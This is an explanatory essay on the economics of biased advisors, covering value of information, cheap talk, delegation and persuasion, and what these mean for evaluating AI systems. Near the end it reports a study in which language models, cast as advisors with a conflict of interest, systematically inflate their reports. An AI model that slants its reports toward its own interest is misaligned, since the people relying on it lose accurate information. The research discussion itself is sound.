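# Why biased advisors can still improve decisions, and what that means for AI evaluation

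## What does it mean for an advisor to be biased, and to be useful?

An advisor is biased if its advice leans systematically in one direction, as opposed to erring at random. The advisor may be a person, a newspaper, a measuring instrument or an AI system. A stockbroker may regularly overrate one company's funds, for example, and a thermometer may regularly read too high. An advisor is useful to someone who decides better with the advice than without it. Economists and statisticians treat bias and usefulness as separate properties, although in everyday speech people tend to assume that a biased advisor can't be useful. On the technical definitions, a heavily biased advisor can help a great deal, and an unbiased one can be nearly worthless. Testing an AI system's answers for bias therefore doesn't show whether they improve anyone's decisions.

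### A decision with and without advice

In the standard model of advice, the best choice depends on a fact the decision maker does not know, which economists call the state. The decision maker starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible states. After the advisor makes a report, the decision maker revises the prior into a posterior and chooses an action. The payoff depends on both the action and the state.

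The value of information is the expected payoff of deciding with the advice minus the expected payoff of deciding without it. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, writes it as follows, with a for the action, θ for the state, s for the report and u for the payoff:

value = E[ maxₐ E(u(a, θ) | s) ] − maxₐ E(u(a, θ))

The first term is the average payoff of someone who picks the best action after each possible report. The second is the average payoff of someone who picks the best action using only the prior. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and a correct guess pays 1 while a wrong one pays nothing. Guessing without advice earns 1/2 on average. Following an advisor who is right with probability q > 1/2 earns q on average, so the advice is worth q − 1/2.

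This value is never negative for someone who understands the source, because they can always ignore the report. But it can be zero even when the advice carries information. For example, a decision maker might have an advisor who is right three times in four and add a second, independent advisor who is equally accurate. When the two agree, the decision maker does what the first alone would have recommended. When they disagree, the odds are back to even, and any guess is right half the time. Accuracy stays at 75%, so the second opinion changes the decision maker's beliefs but has no value for this decision. Value therefore depends on the decision and the prior as well as on the source.

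The formula also assumes a competent listener. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014) point out in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* that to get the maximum payoff, a decision maker has to know or estimate both the prior and the way the source turns states into reports. Real listeners may not do this. The two extreme cases are a discounting user, who knows the advisor's bias and corrects for it, and a face-value user, who takes the advice literally. The same advisor can be excellent for the discounting user and harmful to the face-value user.

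### Three things that people call bias

The word covers at least three different things, and they can come apart. The thermometer has a systematic shift in its reports and no stake in what anyone does about the temperature. A broker who earns commission on one fund has a conflict of interest, that is, a reason to want a decision that is not the best one for the client. Whether the broker's advice also leans is a further matter. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, model news owners who want readers to take a particular action, and in their model a lone owner tilts the reports once the wish to persuade is strong enough relative to the revenue from readers who would leave. A conflict of interest gives grounds for expecting a shift. It is not itself a shift. (How much a listener can learn from an advisor with such a motive is a problem in strategy.)

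The third is selective presentation. Gentzkow and his co-authors compare three reports of a battle between American troops and Iraqis in the city of Samarra in 2003. Fox News reported "at least 54" Iraqi dead, and only Fox mentioned that eight were captured. The New York Times wrote "as many as 54", and only the Times reported the anger of local people. Only Al Jazeera reported that all the bodies at the city's hospital were civilians. The three reports give sharply different impressions, yet every sentence in them could be true. Slant, meaning bias in how news or political information is selected or presented, often works this way.

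*How Do People Choose Between Biased Information Sources?* (Charness, Oprea and Yuksel, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment in which subjects guessed whether a ball was orange or green, with help from a computerized advisor whose habits they knew. An advisor biased by commission gives false reports. For example, one always answers "orange" when the ball is orange, but when the ball is green it answers "green" only 70% of the time and "orange" the other 30%. An advisor biased by omission never gives a false answer but leaves some true things unsaid. It reveals an orange ball 70% of the time and a green one only 30% of the time, and otherwise gives no answer. Orange is therefore overrepresented among its answers. But its silence is also evidence, because it follows green balls more often than orange ones, so a listener who hears nothing should raise their estimate of the chance that the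 ball is green.

Gentzkow and colleagues draw the line differently. They use "distortion" for both lying and needless omission, such as when an outlet buries a scandal in the party it likes. They use "filtering" for reports that have to be less detailed than the facts, such as short articles and editorial endorsements. The distinction matters because even an honest advisor has to choose what to include in a report that can't cover everything.

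Gentzkow and colleagues cover all these cases with one definition, based on how bias affects beliefs. Suppose a reader believes that an outlet follows a certain reporting policy and draws the correct inferences from that belief. The outlet then switches to a second policy without the reader knowing. The possible stories stay the same, and so does the ranking of which stories favour which side. The second policy is biased to the right of the first if the reader's beliefs now tend to end up further to the right, meaning that for any point on the scale of beliefs, the chance of landing to the right of it is at least as great as before. Charness and colleagues restate this definition for their orange and green advisors.

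The definition is comparative. It places one policy to the right of another, and only in special cases is there a zero point that deserves to be called "unbiased". It also describes a reader who is wrong about the policy. How well a reader does when they know the policy is a separate question, which is why the same authors can write that there is "no inherent link between bias and welfare".

### Bias and noise

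When reports are numbers, the cost of bias has a simple arithmetic. Let the true temperature be x and the reading x + b + e, where b is the fixed bias and e is noise, a random error that averages zero. The error of the reading is b + e, and its square is b² + 2be + e². Over many readings the middle term averages to zero, because e does, and the last term averages to the variance of the noise. So

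expected squared error = bias² + noise variance

Suppose one thermometer always reads exactly 3 degrees high, while a second is right on average but its readings scatter with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. By the formula, the first has an expected squared error of 9 and the second of 4, so the second is better for a buyer who will take the readings at face value. But a buyer who knows about the shift should choose the first, because subtracting 3 gives the exact temperature every time. A single reading from the second thermometer can't be corrected this way, because nobody knows whether it is too high or too low.

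Whether a face-value user gains from either instrument depends on what that user would have believed otherwise. With no thermometer the best guess is the average of the prior, and the expected squared error of that guess is the variance of the prior. Replacing the guess with the reading is an improvement exactly when

bias² + noise variance < prior variance

Someone outdoors in a changeable climate might have a prior with a standard deviation of 5 degrees (a variance of 25). Indoors, the standard deviation might be 2.5 degrees (a variance of 6.25). The table gives the expected squared error for each case. The last row uses a formula Liang derives for normally distributed errors, in which someone who optimally weighs a noisy reading against the prior has an expected squared error of prior variance × noise variance ÷ (prior variance + noise variance).

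| | Outdoors | Indoors |
|---|---|---|
| No thermometer | 25 | 6.25 |
| Always 3 degrees high, at face value | 9 | 9 |
| Always 3 degrees high, corrected | 0 | 0 |
| Scattered, at face value | 4 | 4 |
| Scattered, weighed against the prior | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Someone who takes the biased thermometer at face value does better with it outdoors but worse indoors, where a plain guess was already more accurate than a reading 3 degrees off. The less people know to begin with, the more bias they can tolerate, and they can tolerate still more if they only partly trust the reading. If a person settles halfway between the reading and their prior guess, their expected squared error is a quarter of the reading's plus a quarter of the prior variance. They therefore gain as long as the reading's expected squared error is below three times the prior variance. Even indoors, settling halfway lowers the expected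 squared error from 6.25 to about 3.8.

This sum depends on measuring harm by squared error and on the bias staying the same from one reading to the next. Bias and noise are not interchangeable for every purpose, because averaging many readings would shrink the scattered thermometer's error towards zero but leave the biased one's 3-degree error unchanged. Phillips, Eberhardt and Parry (1997), in *Guidelines for Expressing the Uncertainty of Measurement Results Containing Uncorrected Bias*, warn industrial users against treating a known bias as another random error when they quote margins of uncertainty, since the quoted confidence level then no longer matches the real one.

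They describe a real counterpart to the biased thermometer, a manufacturer whose position indicators all read about 0.5% too high, with a spread of only 0.1% between units. Subtracting 0.5% would remove nearly all of the error. But the manufacturer may leave the bias in, because adjusting the process or correcting each unit costs money and the indicators already meet the customer's 1% requirement. NIST's *Treatment of uncorrected bias*, a handbook page from the US standards institute, adds that corrections by hand are slow and prone to error, and that laboratories sometimes document a bias without understanding its cause well enough to justify a correction. So even engineers who know the size of a stable bias may not correct for it.

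### Ranking sources for every decision at once

The thermometer example has one kind of decision and one measure of error. A more general question is when one source is better than another for everyone, whatever their prior and whatever they have to decide. The statistician David Blackwell answered this in the mid-twentieth century, building on an idea of Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman.

Source B is a garbling, or scrambling, of source A if someone who sees only A's reports, and knows nothing else about the state, could produce reports just like B's by altering A's according to a fixed rule, which may involve chance. Blackwell's theorem is that A is at least as good as B for every decision maker exactly when B is a garbling of A. If B is a garbling of A, anyone who has A can do the scrambling themselves and act as a user of B would, so having A is never worse. The converse, that A is at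 least as good for everyone only if B is a garbling of A, is harder to prove. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved it for two states and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed the last restriction, which was that the sources have finitely many possible reports.

Charness and colleagues used one pair of advisors that this ordering can rank. Both lean towards orange: they always answer "orange" for an orange ball, and they also answer "orange" for some green balls. When the ball is green, the first advisor answers "green" 70% of the time and the second 30%. Randomly changing four in seven of the first advisor's "green" answers to "orange" reproduces the second advisor, so the first is better for everyone.

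A known and invertible distortion does not lower an advisor's rank in this ordering. A thermometer that reads 3 degrees high ranks the same as a perfect one, because adding or subtracting 3 turns either reading into the other, so each is a garbling of the other. The scattered thermometer ranks below both, since we can imitate it by subtracting 3 from the biased reading and adding random error. But if an outlet sometimes reports the opposite of what it found, and readers cannot tell when, they cannot undo the distortion, and its reports are strictly less informative than truthful ones.

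Both conditions, known and invertible, are necessary. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (Immorlica, Lucier and colleagues, 2026) compares learners who see where each report comes from with learners who do not, and gives summaries written by large language models as an example of the second situation. A source that always tells the truth and one that always states the opposite are equally informative to a listener who can tell them apart, but an unlabeled, half-and-half mix of their reports carries no information.

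Truthful reporting has a limited advantage over distortion. Gentzkow and colleagues note that when two outlets hold the same facts, a truthful report is at least as informative as any distorted one. A distorting advisor can therefore do better than a truthful one only if it knows something the truthful one does not. When outlets filter facts, even this limited advantage disappears. An outlet that always picks the facts most favourable to the right is best for some decisions, and one that always picks those most favourable to the left is best for others. Gentzkow and colleagues write that a centrist rule that reports the average of the facts has "no special normative status".

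In most comparisons between real advisors, neither is better for every decision. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, call Blackwell's requirement demanding. In a test between two hypotheses, the better source has to allow both fewer false alarms and fewer misses than any test that uses the other source. When two advisors lean in opposite directions, usually neither meets this requirement. Suppose three balls in four are orange, so that always guessing "orange" is wrong 25% of the time. An advisor who misreports 30% of green balls and no orange ones reduces the error to 7.5%. An advisor with the opposite bias, who misreports 30% of orange balls and no green ones, reduces it only to 22.5%. If three balls in four are green instead, the two error rates are swapped. Which advisor is better therefore depends on the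 mix of balls, but in both cases either advisor is better than none.

Economists have looked for ways to rank more pairs of sources by requiring less than Blackwell's ordering does. One is to consider only decisions in which higher actions suit higher states, as a stronger dose suits a more severe illness. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) explains that, under this restriction, an ordering due to the statistician Erich Lehmann ranks pairs that Blackwell's cannot. Another approach, used in *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019), is to study what a source is worth to a given person instead of seeking a universal ranking. This second approach is hard to avoid with biased advisors, because so much depends on what the listener already believes, knows about the advisor and would have done otherwise. The question is therefore when people who consult a biased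 advisor decide better than they would have with no advisor, or with a neutral one who knows less.

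## How much can an advisor with different interests credibly tell you?

Someone who knows that a thermometer reads 3 degrees high can subtract 3 to get the true temperature, because the error stays the same whatever its owner does. A person with a stake in the decision is harder to correct for. If a contractor learns that customers subtract a tenth from every estimate, the contractor can raise the estimates to compensate. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyzes what happens when both sides reason like this and the advice is cheap talk, meaning that it has no direct effect on either side's payoffs, binds nobody and can't be verified. It shows that an advisor with a moderate conflict of interest can credibly give rough information, but not exact information.

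Suppose the contractor has inspected a house and knows what fraction of the wiring needs replacing. That fraction is the state, θ, and the owner thinks every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The owner wants to replace exactly θ, while the contractor would like to replace a little more, θ + b. If a is the fraction they end up replacing, the payoffs are

owner: −(a − θ)²

contractor: −(a − θ − b)²

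Each side therefore loses the square of the distance between what happens and what they wanted. Both know b. Economists usually call b the advisor's bias, but strictly it is a conflict of interest, since it measures what the contractor wants rather than what the contractor will say, which we have yet to work out.

### Why exact honesty fails and vagueness survives

Let b be 0.05, and suppose the owner believes whatever number the contractor reports. A contractor who finds that 0.40 of the wiring is bad will report 0.45. Once the owner learns to subtract 0.05, the contractor will report 0.50, and so on. A more complicated code wouldn't help either. If the owner could work out θ exactly from each message, the owner would replace exactly that share of the wiring, so the contractor would do better by sending the message meant for θ + 0.05.

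The argument depends on the contractor being able to exaggerate by a small amount. *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides (Wolitzky 2024), gives an example with four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, and a bias of b = 3/16. An advisor who sees 0 and expects to be believed will claim 1/4, because the resulting action is 1/16 from the advisor's ideal, while telling the truth would leave it 3/16 away. If b were below 1/8, claiming 1/4 would overshoot the ideal by more than honesty undershoots it, so the advisor would tell the truth. Vague language creates the same wide spacing between possible claims when the scale is continuous.

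Suppose the contractor says only that "a little", "some" or "most" of the wiring is bad, and the owner interprets each phrase as a range of states. The owner's best response to a phrase is the midpoint of its range. The contractor can no longer push the decision up by 0.05. To get more wiring replaced, the contractor must use the next phrase up, which may lead to far more work than even the contractor wants.

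For this to be an equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing their own behaviour, the boundaries have to fall in the right places. A contractor whose θ lies exactly on a boundary must be indifferent between the two phrases. Otherwise contractors on one side of the boundary would switch phrases too. This contractor's ideal action is b above the boundary, so the two midpoints must be equally far from that point. The upper midpoint is half the upper interval above the boundary, and the lower one is half the lower interval below it, so

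upper length/2 − b = lower length/2 + b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it, so the contractor's statements are most precise when they go against the contractor's own interest. For example, "a little" covers a narrower range than "most".

The growing lengths also limit how many intervals can fit. If there are N of them and the lowest has length L, the lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. L has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if

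2N(N − 1)b < 1

The contractor can credibly distinguish two intervals only if b is below 1/4, and three only if b is below 1/12. When b is 1/4 or more, the contractor can't credibly say anything.

The owner's expected loss follows from the lengths. Within an interval the squared error averages the length squared over 12, and weighting each interval by its probability gives a total of

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

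The first term is the loss that N equal intervals would leave. The second is the extra loss because the intervals are unequal.

With b = 0.05, three intervals are possible but four are not, because 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6 is below 1 and 2 × 4 × 3 × 0.05 = 1.2 is above it. The intervals have lengths 0.133, 0.333 and 0.533, so the cut-offs are at about 0.133 and 0.467, and the owner replaces 0.067, 0.3 or 0.733 of the wiring. With no advice, the owner would replace half the wiring, and the expected loss would be about 0.0833. The contractor's advice reduces it to about 0.0159, a cut of about four fifths, even though the owner knows the contractor wants to sell more work.

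The table gives the same quantities for other values of b, several of them from *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026). The last column covers the case where the advisor makes the decision.

| b | Most intervals possible | Listener's loss with advice | Share of no-advice loss removed | Loss if the advisor decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 96% | 0.0001 |
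| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 84% | 0.0016 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 81% | 0.0025 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 68% | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 58% | 0.0144 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 27% | 0.0400 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0% | 0.0625 |

The conflict of interest makes the contractor's advice less detailed, but it doesn't mislead the owner on average. After hearing "most", the owner replaces 0.733 of the wiring, though the share that needs replacing could be anything from 0.467 to 1. The owner will sometimes replace too much and sometimes too little, but these errors cancel out.

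The contractor gains nothing from the conflict either. The contractor's expected loss here is 0.0184, which is the owner's loss plus b², so both would like as many intervals as possible.

The owner and contractor may not reach the three-interval equilibrium. An equilibrium with no communication always exists. If the owner ignores everything the contractor says, the contractor has no reason to say anything informative, so the owner is right to ignore it. With b = 0.05 there is also a two-interval equilibrium, with a loss of 0.0233. Crawford and Sobel thought it natural to expect the most informative equilibrium. Wolitzky describes a later argument for this by Chen, Kartik and Sobel, based on whether an advisor who sees the lowest possible state would want to prove it. Here, that advisor is a contractor who sees that the wiring is fine and whose ideal is 0.05. The contractor gets 0.067 in the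 three-interval equilibrium, which is close enough that they are content to say "a little". They get 0.2 with two intervals and 0.5 with no communication, and in both cases would rather admit that the wiring is fine. Those two equilibria look fragile because the owner could easily believe an admission that goes against the contractor's interest.

This assumes that the contractor wants only a bit more than the owner does. A contractor who wanted to rewire the whole house regardless could say nothing credible about the fraction. But even an advisor like that may be credible on a second question. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods, cares only about making a sale, and knows what each good is worth to the buyer. The seller gains nothing by recommending the worse one. Saying which good is better raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and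 leaves the buyer better off too.

### Letting the advisor decide

The owner could also hand the decision to the contractor. The contractor would replace θ + 0.05, and the owner would lose b² = 0.0025, less than a sixth of the loss from talking. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that delegating is better than communicating if the conflict isn't too large relative to the decision maker's uncertainty. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, notes that in the uniform-quadratic case, delegation is better for every b below 1/4, the range in which cheap talk can convey any information.

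Delegating does better than talking when the conflict of interest, b, is small, because the loss from delegating shrinks faster. For small b, the loss from talking is roughly b/3 and the loss from delegating is b², so halving b halves the loss from talking and quarters the loss from delegating. When b is 0.05, delegated decisions are always off by 0.05 in the same direction, while decisions made after talking are right on average but have a typical error of about 0.13.

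Delegation only works if the owner can't take the decision back. If the contractor proposes to replace 0.45 of the wiring, the owner can infer that 0.40 needs replacing, and would now prefer to do that. A contractor who sees this coming retreats to vague phrases. So it is the owner's ability to correct for the conflict that destroys the detail. A gullible owner who took every number literally would lose only about 0.0024, far less than the shrewd one. (This stops being an advantage once b is large, since a gullible owner does worse than one with no advice when b is above roughly 0.33.)

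Partial control has mixed results. Dessein finds that keeping a veto usually makes the decision maker worse off, unless the conflict is extreme, but a cap helps. According to Wolitzky, when b is below 1/2, the owner does best by letting the contractor choose any fraction up to 1 − b, which reduces the loss from 0.0025 to about 0.0023 when b = 0.05. When the decision is a plain yes or no, much of the difference between taking advice and delegating disappears, because always following the advisor's recommendation has the same result as letting the advisor decide.

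### Ways to get more out of the same advisor

Making communication slightly less reliable can improve it. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) suppose that the listener occasionally receives a random message instead of the one sent. With a bias of b = 0.1 and perfect transmission, the best equilibrium has two intervals, with a cut-off at 0.3 and a loss of 0.0308. If one message in 126 is replaced, there is an equilibrium with three intervals, with cut-offs at 0.04 and 0.32, and the loss falls to 0.0300.

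In this equilibrium, advisors in the lowest interval use nearly all the available messages, while those in each of the other two always send one particular message. An erroneous message therefore almost certainly looks like one from the lowest interval. Because a low message may be an error, the listener responds to it by choosing 0.10 instead of the interval's midpoint of 0.02. That is closer to what an advisor with a low state wants, so this advisor has less reason to exaggerate. The finer intervals alone would cut the loss to 0.0280, but the errors and the listener's caution cancel most of that gain.

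Blume and colleagues show that a small amount of noise helps for almost every b below 1/2, though often only slightly. With the best amount of noise, the loss is b(1 − b)/3. They cite a result by Goltsman and colleagues showing that no impartial go-between who filters the messages can do better. With b = 0.05, the loss is 0.0158, against 0.0159 without noise. The gain matters more when b is between 1/4 and 1/2, because ordinary cheap talk then conveys nothing. With b = 0.3, the best noisy arrangement reduces the loss from 0.083 to 0.070.

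A long relationship can achieve much more. In *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025), the same advisor and listener meet repeatedly and settle on an arrangement in which the listener learns the state, θ, and moves from it towards the advisor's preferred choice by at most half of b. With b = 0.05, the listener's loss is at most about 0.0006.

Advisors may also dislike lying, or fear that someone will check their claims. Kartik adds a penalty to Crawford and Sobel's model that grows with the gap between the advisor's claim and the truth. In the equilibria he studies, advisors almost always exaggerate. Those who observe low states each make a different claim, which the listener can decode exactly, while those who observe the highest states all claim the maximum because they can't claim anything higher. The listener expects exaggeration and discounts for it, so an advisor who told the truth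 would lead the listener to conclude that the state was lower than it is.

Suppose exaggerating lowers the advisor's payoff by a quarter of the squared exaggeration, and b is again 0.05. By Kartik's formulas, an advisor who sees 0.32 claims 0.50, and the listener correctly infers 0.32. The listener can likewise infer every state up to about 0.80 from the advisor's exaggerated claim. Above that, the listener learns only that the state is high. The listener's expected loss is about 0.0007, lower than under either cheap talk or delegation. A test that compared these claims with the facts would show a large upward bias in nearly all of them, but they are far more useful to this listener than the unbiased, vague phrases of the cheap-talk equilibrium.

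A user who takes the advisor's claims at face value would do worse. Kartik shows that the possibility of meeting such a user affects the advisor much as a penalty for lying would, because a big exaggeration would push that user further than even the advisor wants. If the advisor can't tell which users discount its claims, those who do may get more precise information because of the face-value users, who still believe the inflated claims.

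If an advisor can stay silent but cannot lie, the listener may be able to learn everything the advisor knows. Kartik describes the standard argument, due to Grossman and Milgrom, for an advisor who always wants the listener to believe that the state is high. The listener assumes the worst of anyone who withholds something, so an advisor with the best news discloses it to avoid being taken for one with worse news. An advisor with the next-best news then has the same reason to disclose, and so on down to the worst news. The argument holds when the listener is suspicious enough and knows that the advisor has the facts.

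### Committing in advance

In all of these models, the advisor learns the state first and then decides what to say. Bayesian persuasion, a model introduced by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, instead lets the advisor commit beforehand to a rule for what to reveal. According to *On the Price of Transparency* (2023), an advisor who can commit in the uniform-quadratic case would reveal the state fully, however large b is. The advisor's expected loss is the listener's loss plus b², and nothing the advisor reveals can change b², so the advisor does best by reducing the listener's loss to zero. With b = 0.05, the contractor's own loss would fall from 0.0184 to 0.0025. The contractor would therefore like to promise honesty, but nobody has a reason to believe the promise.

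Commitment helps the decision-maker less when the advisor wants the same action in every state. Suppose a drug has a one-in-three chance of being good, and a regulator approves it if it is at least as likely to be good as bad. The company commits to a trial that every good drug and half of the bad ones pass. A drug that passes is equally likely to be good or bad, so the regulator approves it, and the company wins approval two times in three. The trial changes the regulator's beliefs but has no value to the regulator, which makes the right decision two times in three, the same as if it rejected every drug without a trial.

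### What the result assumes

Crawford and Sobel's result requires a listener who knows b and draws the right inferences from it. Both requirements are demanding. Users of an AI system may not even know whether its aims differ from theirs, and people in laboratory tests often fail to draw the right inferences. Knowing more about the subject doesn't always help the listener, either. In *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, Moreno de Barreda (2010) finds that giving the listener private evidence about the state can make the advisor's messages less informative.

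The result also assumes that the advisor already has the facts. Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015) considers an advisor who must spend resources to learn them. This advisor passes on everything learned, because there is little point in gathering detail only to hide it. Deimen and Szalay (2017) let the advisor choose what to learn about each side's ideal action. In some cases, the need to persuade leads the advisor to gather information that is equally useful to both sides, and communication then works better than delegating the decision to the advisor.

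Finally, the analysis assumes a strategic advisor, but language models asked to play that part haven't acted strategically. Hasani Balyani and colleagues told eight models the state, the value of b and both sides' payoffs, and had each send a message. The models mostly announced the state plus b, rather than an interval. With b = 0.01, 99.5% of the reports were within 0.002 of that sum. This error is a constant offset, like the thermometer's, so a user who subtracts b can remove it completely. A user who took the reports at face value would lose only about b². With b = 0.04, that is 0.0016, compared with the 0.0132 that a rational listener loses with a strategic advisor.

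The more capable models could give intervals instead. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the theory allows, the four reasoning models gave a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages, depending on the model and on b, and the other four almost never did. But the "listener" in this experiment was a statistical procedure that learned to decode whatever the models sent, and with such a listener the advisor gets a higher payoff from full disclosure than from intervals. The experiment therefore doesn't show what these models would do when being vague gives them a higher payoff.

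## When is a slanted advisor worth more than a neutral one?

In the examples so far, listeners gained from a biased advisor in spite of the bias, but sometimes the bias is the reason for the gain. *The value of biased information* (Calvert, 1985) showed that a rational decision maker may do best to consult an advisor who shares their leaning, even when a neutral advisor would cost no more.

Advice has no value unless it can change the decision. Someone who already plans to go ahead with a project will go ahead if the advisor approves, so only a recommendation against it can matter. If an advisor who likes nearly every such project opposes this one, the evidence against it is probably strong. Opposition from an advisor who dislikes most projects means much less.

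### A minister and three advisors

Suppose a minister must either adopt a reform (R) or leave things alone (L), and thinks there is a 70% chance that the reform is the better choice. Without advice the minister adopts it, and is right 70% of the time. Three advisors are available:

- An enthusiast always says "R" when the reform is better. When it isn't, the enthusiast says "L" half the time and "R" the other half.
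- A neutral advisor is right 75% of the time in either state.
- A sceptic is the enthusiast's mirror image, who always says "L" when L is better but says "R" only half the time when R is better.

All three advisors have the same error rate, 25%, if we weight the two states equally. But a minister who follows the enthusiast is right 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 85% of the time, and one who follows the neutral advisor is right 75% of the time. Following the sceptic gives only 65%, which is worse than the 70% the minister would get with no advice. A minister who understands the sceptic will ignore them and stay at 70%, because even after the sceptic says "L" there is a 54% chance that the reform is better.

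Without advice, the minister would adopt the reform, so advice helps when it stops a bad reform and hurts when it stops a good one. The table shows how often each happens, as a share of all decisions.

| Advisor | Bad reforms stopped | Good reforms stopped | Decisions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Enthusiast | 15% | 0% | 85% |
| Neutral | 22.5% | 17.5% | 75% |
| Sceptic, if followed | 30% | 35% | 65% |

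The enthusiast stops the fewest bad reforms but never stops a good one. When the neutral advisor says "L", the reform is the worse choice only 56% of the time, so the minister gains little from that advice. If the minister were more than 75% sure of the reform, the neutral advisor would be no help, but the enthusiast would still catch half of the bad reforms. If the minister were only 50% sure, all three advisors would be equally useful.

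When two sources sometimes give false reports and have equal but opposite biases, Charness and colleagues' general rule is to choose the one that leans the same way as your prior, because its mistakes happen in the state you think less likely. They add that the intuition to "go with the neutral source" can be misguided.

Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, used Calvert's model to analyze three historical foreign policy decisions. Myers argues that an unexpected recommendation from a biased advisor can alert leaders to the dangers of a proposal before they act, in a way that a neutral advisor can't. Myers also argues that this matters especially to leaders who have to answer for foreign policy mistakes. For example, a president might take more notice when a habitual hawk opposes an airstrike than when a neutral analyst does.

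The minister's example supports this, but it also shows what the president gives up. An "L" from the enthusiast is conclusive, but an "R" is weaker evidence than it would be from the neutral advisor, because the enthusiast says "R" for half of the bad reforms and the neutral advisor does so for only a quarter. An "R" from the enthusiast raises the minister's confidence in the reform from 70% to 82%, while an "R" from the neutral advisor raises it to 87.5%.

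### What counts as equally accurate

The enthusiast's advantage depends partly on how we measure accuracy. The three advisors have equal error rates only if we give the two states equal weight. If we weight the states by the minister's prior, the enthusiast is wrong 15% of the time and the neutral advisor 25%.

Kesavareddigari and Eryilmaz (2020), in *Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent in the Presence of Biased Information Providers*, compare sources with equal weighted error rates. A single biased source is then only as good as a neutral one, since anyone who follows one source makes exactly its errors. Biased sources do better only when the listener combines several. In one of their examples, one answer has a prior of 60% and each of five independent sources is wrong 30% of the time. The listener's final error is about 16% if the sources are neutral, but about 2% if they all lean as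 far as possible towards the less likely answer, because a single report of the likelier answer then proves that answer correct.

The minister's example also assumes that an advisor can trade accuracy in one state for accuracy in the other at a constant rate. Gentzkow and colleagues describe a model by Burke with the same assumption, in which anyone whose prior differs even slightly from 50% benefits most from the most extreme outlet. Burke doesn't explain where this trade-off would come from.

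Gentzkow and his co-authors' own model is more realistic. Every advisor sees the same kind of evidence, a number that tends to be higher when R is better, and each says "R" if the number is above some cut-off. Suppose a cut-off in the middle gives the right answer 75% of the time in either state. The minister, who starts out 70% sure that R is better, does best with an advisor who says "L" only when the evidence favours L by more than 7 to 3, which is just enough to outweigh the prior. This advisor is wrong more often than the neutral one when the two states are weighted equally (29% against 25%). But the minister who follows the biased advice is right 79% of the time instead of 75%, even though the biased advisor has no better information than the neutral one.

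The bias can help only if it changes the advisor's threshold for choosing between "L" and "R", because changing the verdict afterwards only loses information. If someone changed a third of the neutral advisor's "L"s to "R", the minister's accuracy would fall from 75% to 73%.

### Why like-minded advisors are useful

Following a yes-or-no recommendation amounts to delegating the decision, so the best advisor uses the same threshold for saying yes that the minister would use after seeing all the evidence. Suen (2004) makes the same point in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs*. Overcoming a strong prior takes strong evidence, so people predisposed to one action learn little from an advisor who recommends the alternative on slight evidence.

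In *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, Letterie and Swank (1997) turned Calvert's argument into a cheap-talk game. A project is worth p + θ to the policy maker and a + θ to the advisor, and the status quo is worth nothing to either. Only the advisor knows θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between −t and t. The advisor recommends the project whenever a + θ is positive. Letterie and Swank show that the policy maker's expected payoff is highest when the advisor is as keen on the project as the policy maker (a = p).

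Let t be 1 and p be 0.4. By their formula, the policy maker expects 0.40 without advice, 0.45 with a neutral advisor (a = 0) and 0.49 with a like-minded one (a = 0.4). The policy maker would also expect 0.49 if they could see θ directly. An advisor with a = 0.8 is worth no more than the neutral one, because they are so keen on the project that they approve it too often when it is bad. The policy maker ignores any advisor with a below −0.2. So the ideal advisor is biased compared with a neutral outsider but has no conflict of interest with the policy maker.

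But a like-minded advisor may know less than the alternatives. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) studies a leader who can consult an aligned advisor, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. The leader drops the better-informed advisor if that advisor's bias grows large enough.

### When the advisor leans by staying silent

The best choice of advisor reverses when advisors show their bias by withholding the answer. Suppose the sceptic reveals the answer 90% of the time when L is better and 60% when R is better. The enthusiast has these rates swapped, and the neutral advisor reveals the answer 75% of the time whichever is better. The minister still starts with a 70% prior that R is better.

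If the sceptic is silent, the minister should adopt the reform. The minister is then wrong only when L is better and the sceptic hasn't mentioned it, which happens 0.3 × 0.1 = 3% of the time. The sceptic's advice therefore leads to the right decision 97% of the time.

The enthusiast's silence is harder to interpret. In 7% of all cases the enthusiast is silent and R is the better choice, and in 12% the enthusiast is silent and L is better. The minister should therefore treat silence as a warning and drop the reform, which gives the right decision 93% of the time. A minister who treats silence as uninformative will adopt the reform and be right only 88% of the time.

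| Advisor | Silence treated as evidence | Silence treated as no news |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 97% | 97% |
| Neutral | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Enthusiast | 93% | 88% |

For a minister who interprets silence correctly, both biased advisors are better than the neutral one. The sceptic is the best choice for either kind of minister and is also the easiest to use, since silence from the sceptic only supports what the minister was going to do anyway. Charness and colleagues give the corresponding rule, which is to choose the source that leans against your prior when the bias is by omission. (In their experiment, many people chose the wrong source.)

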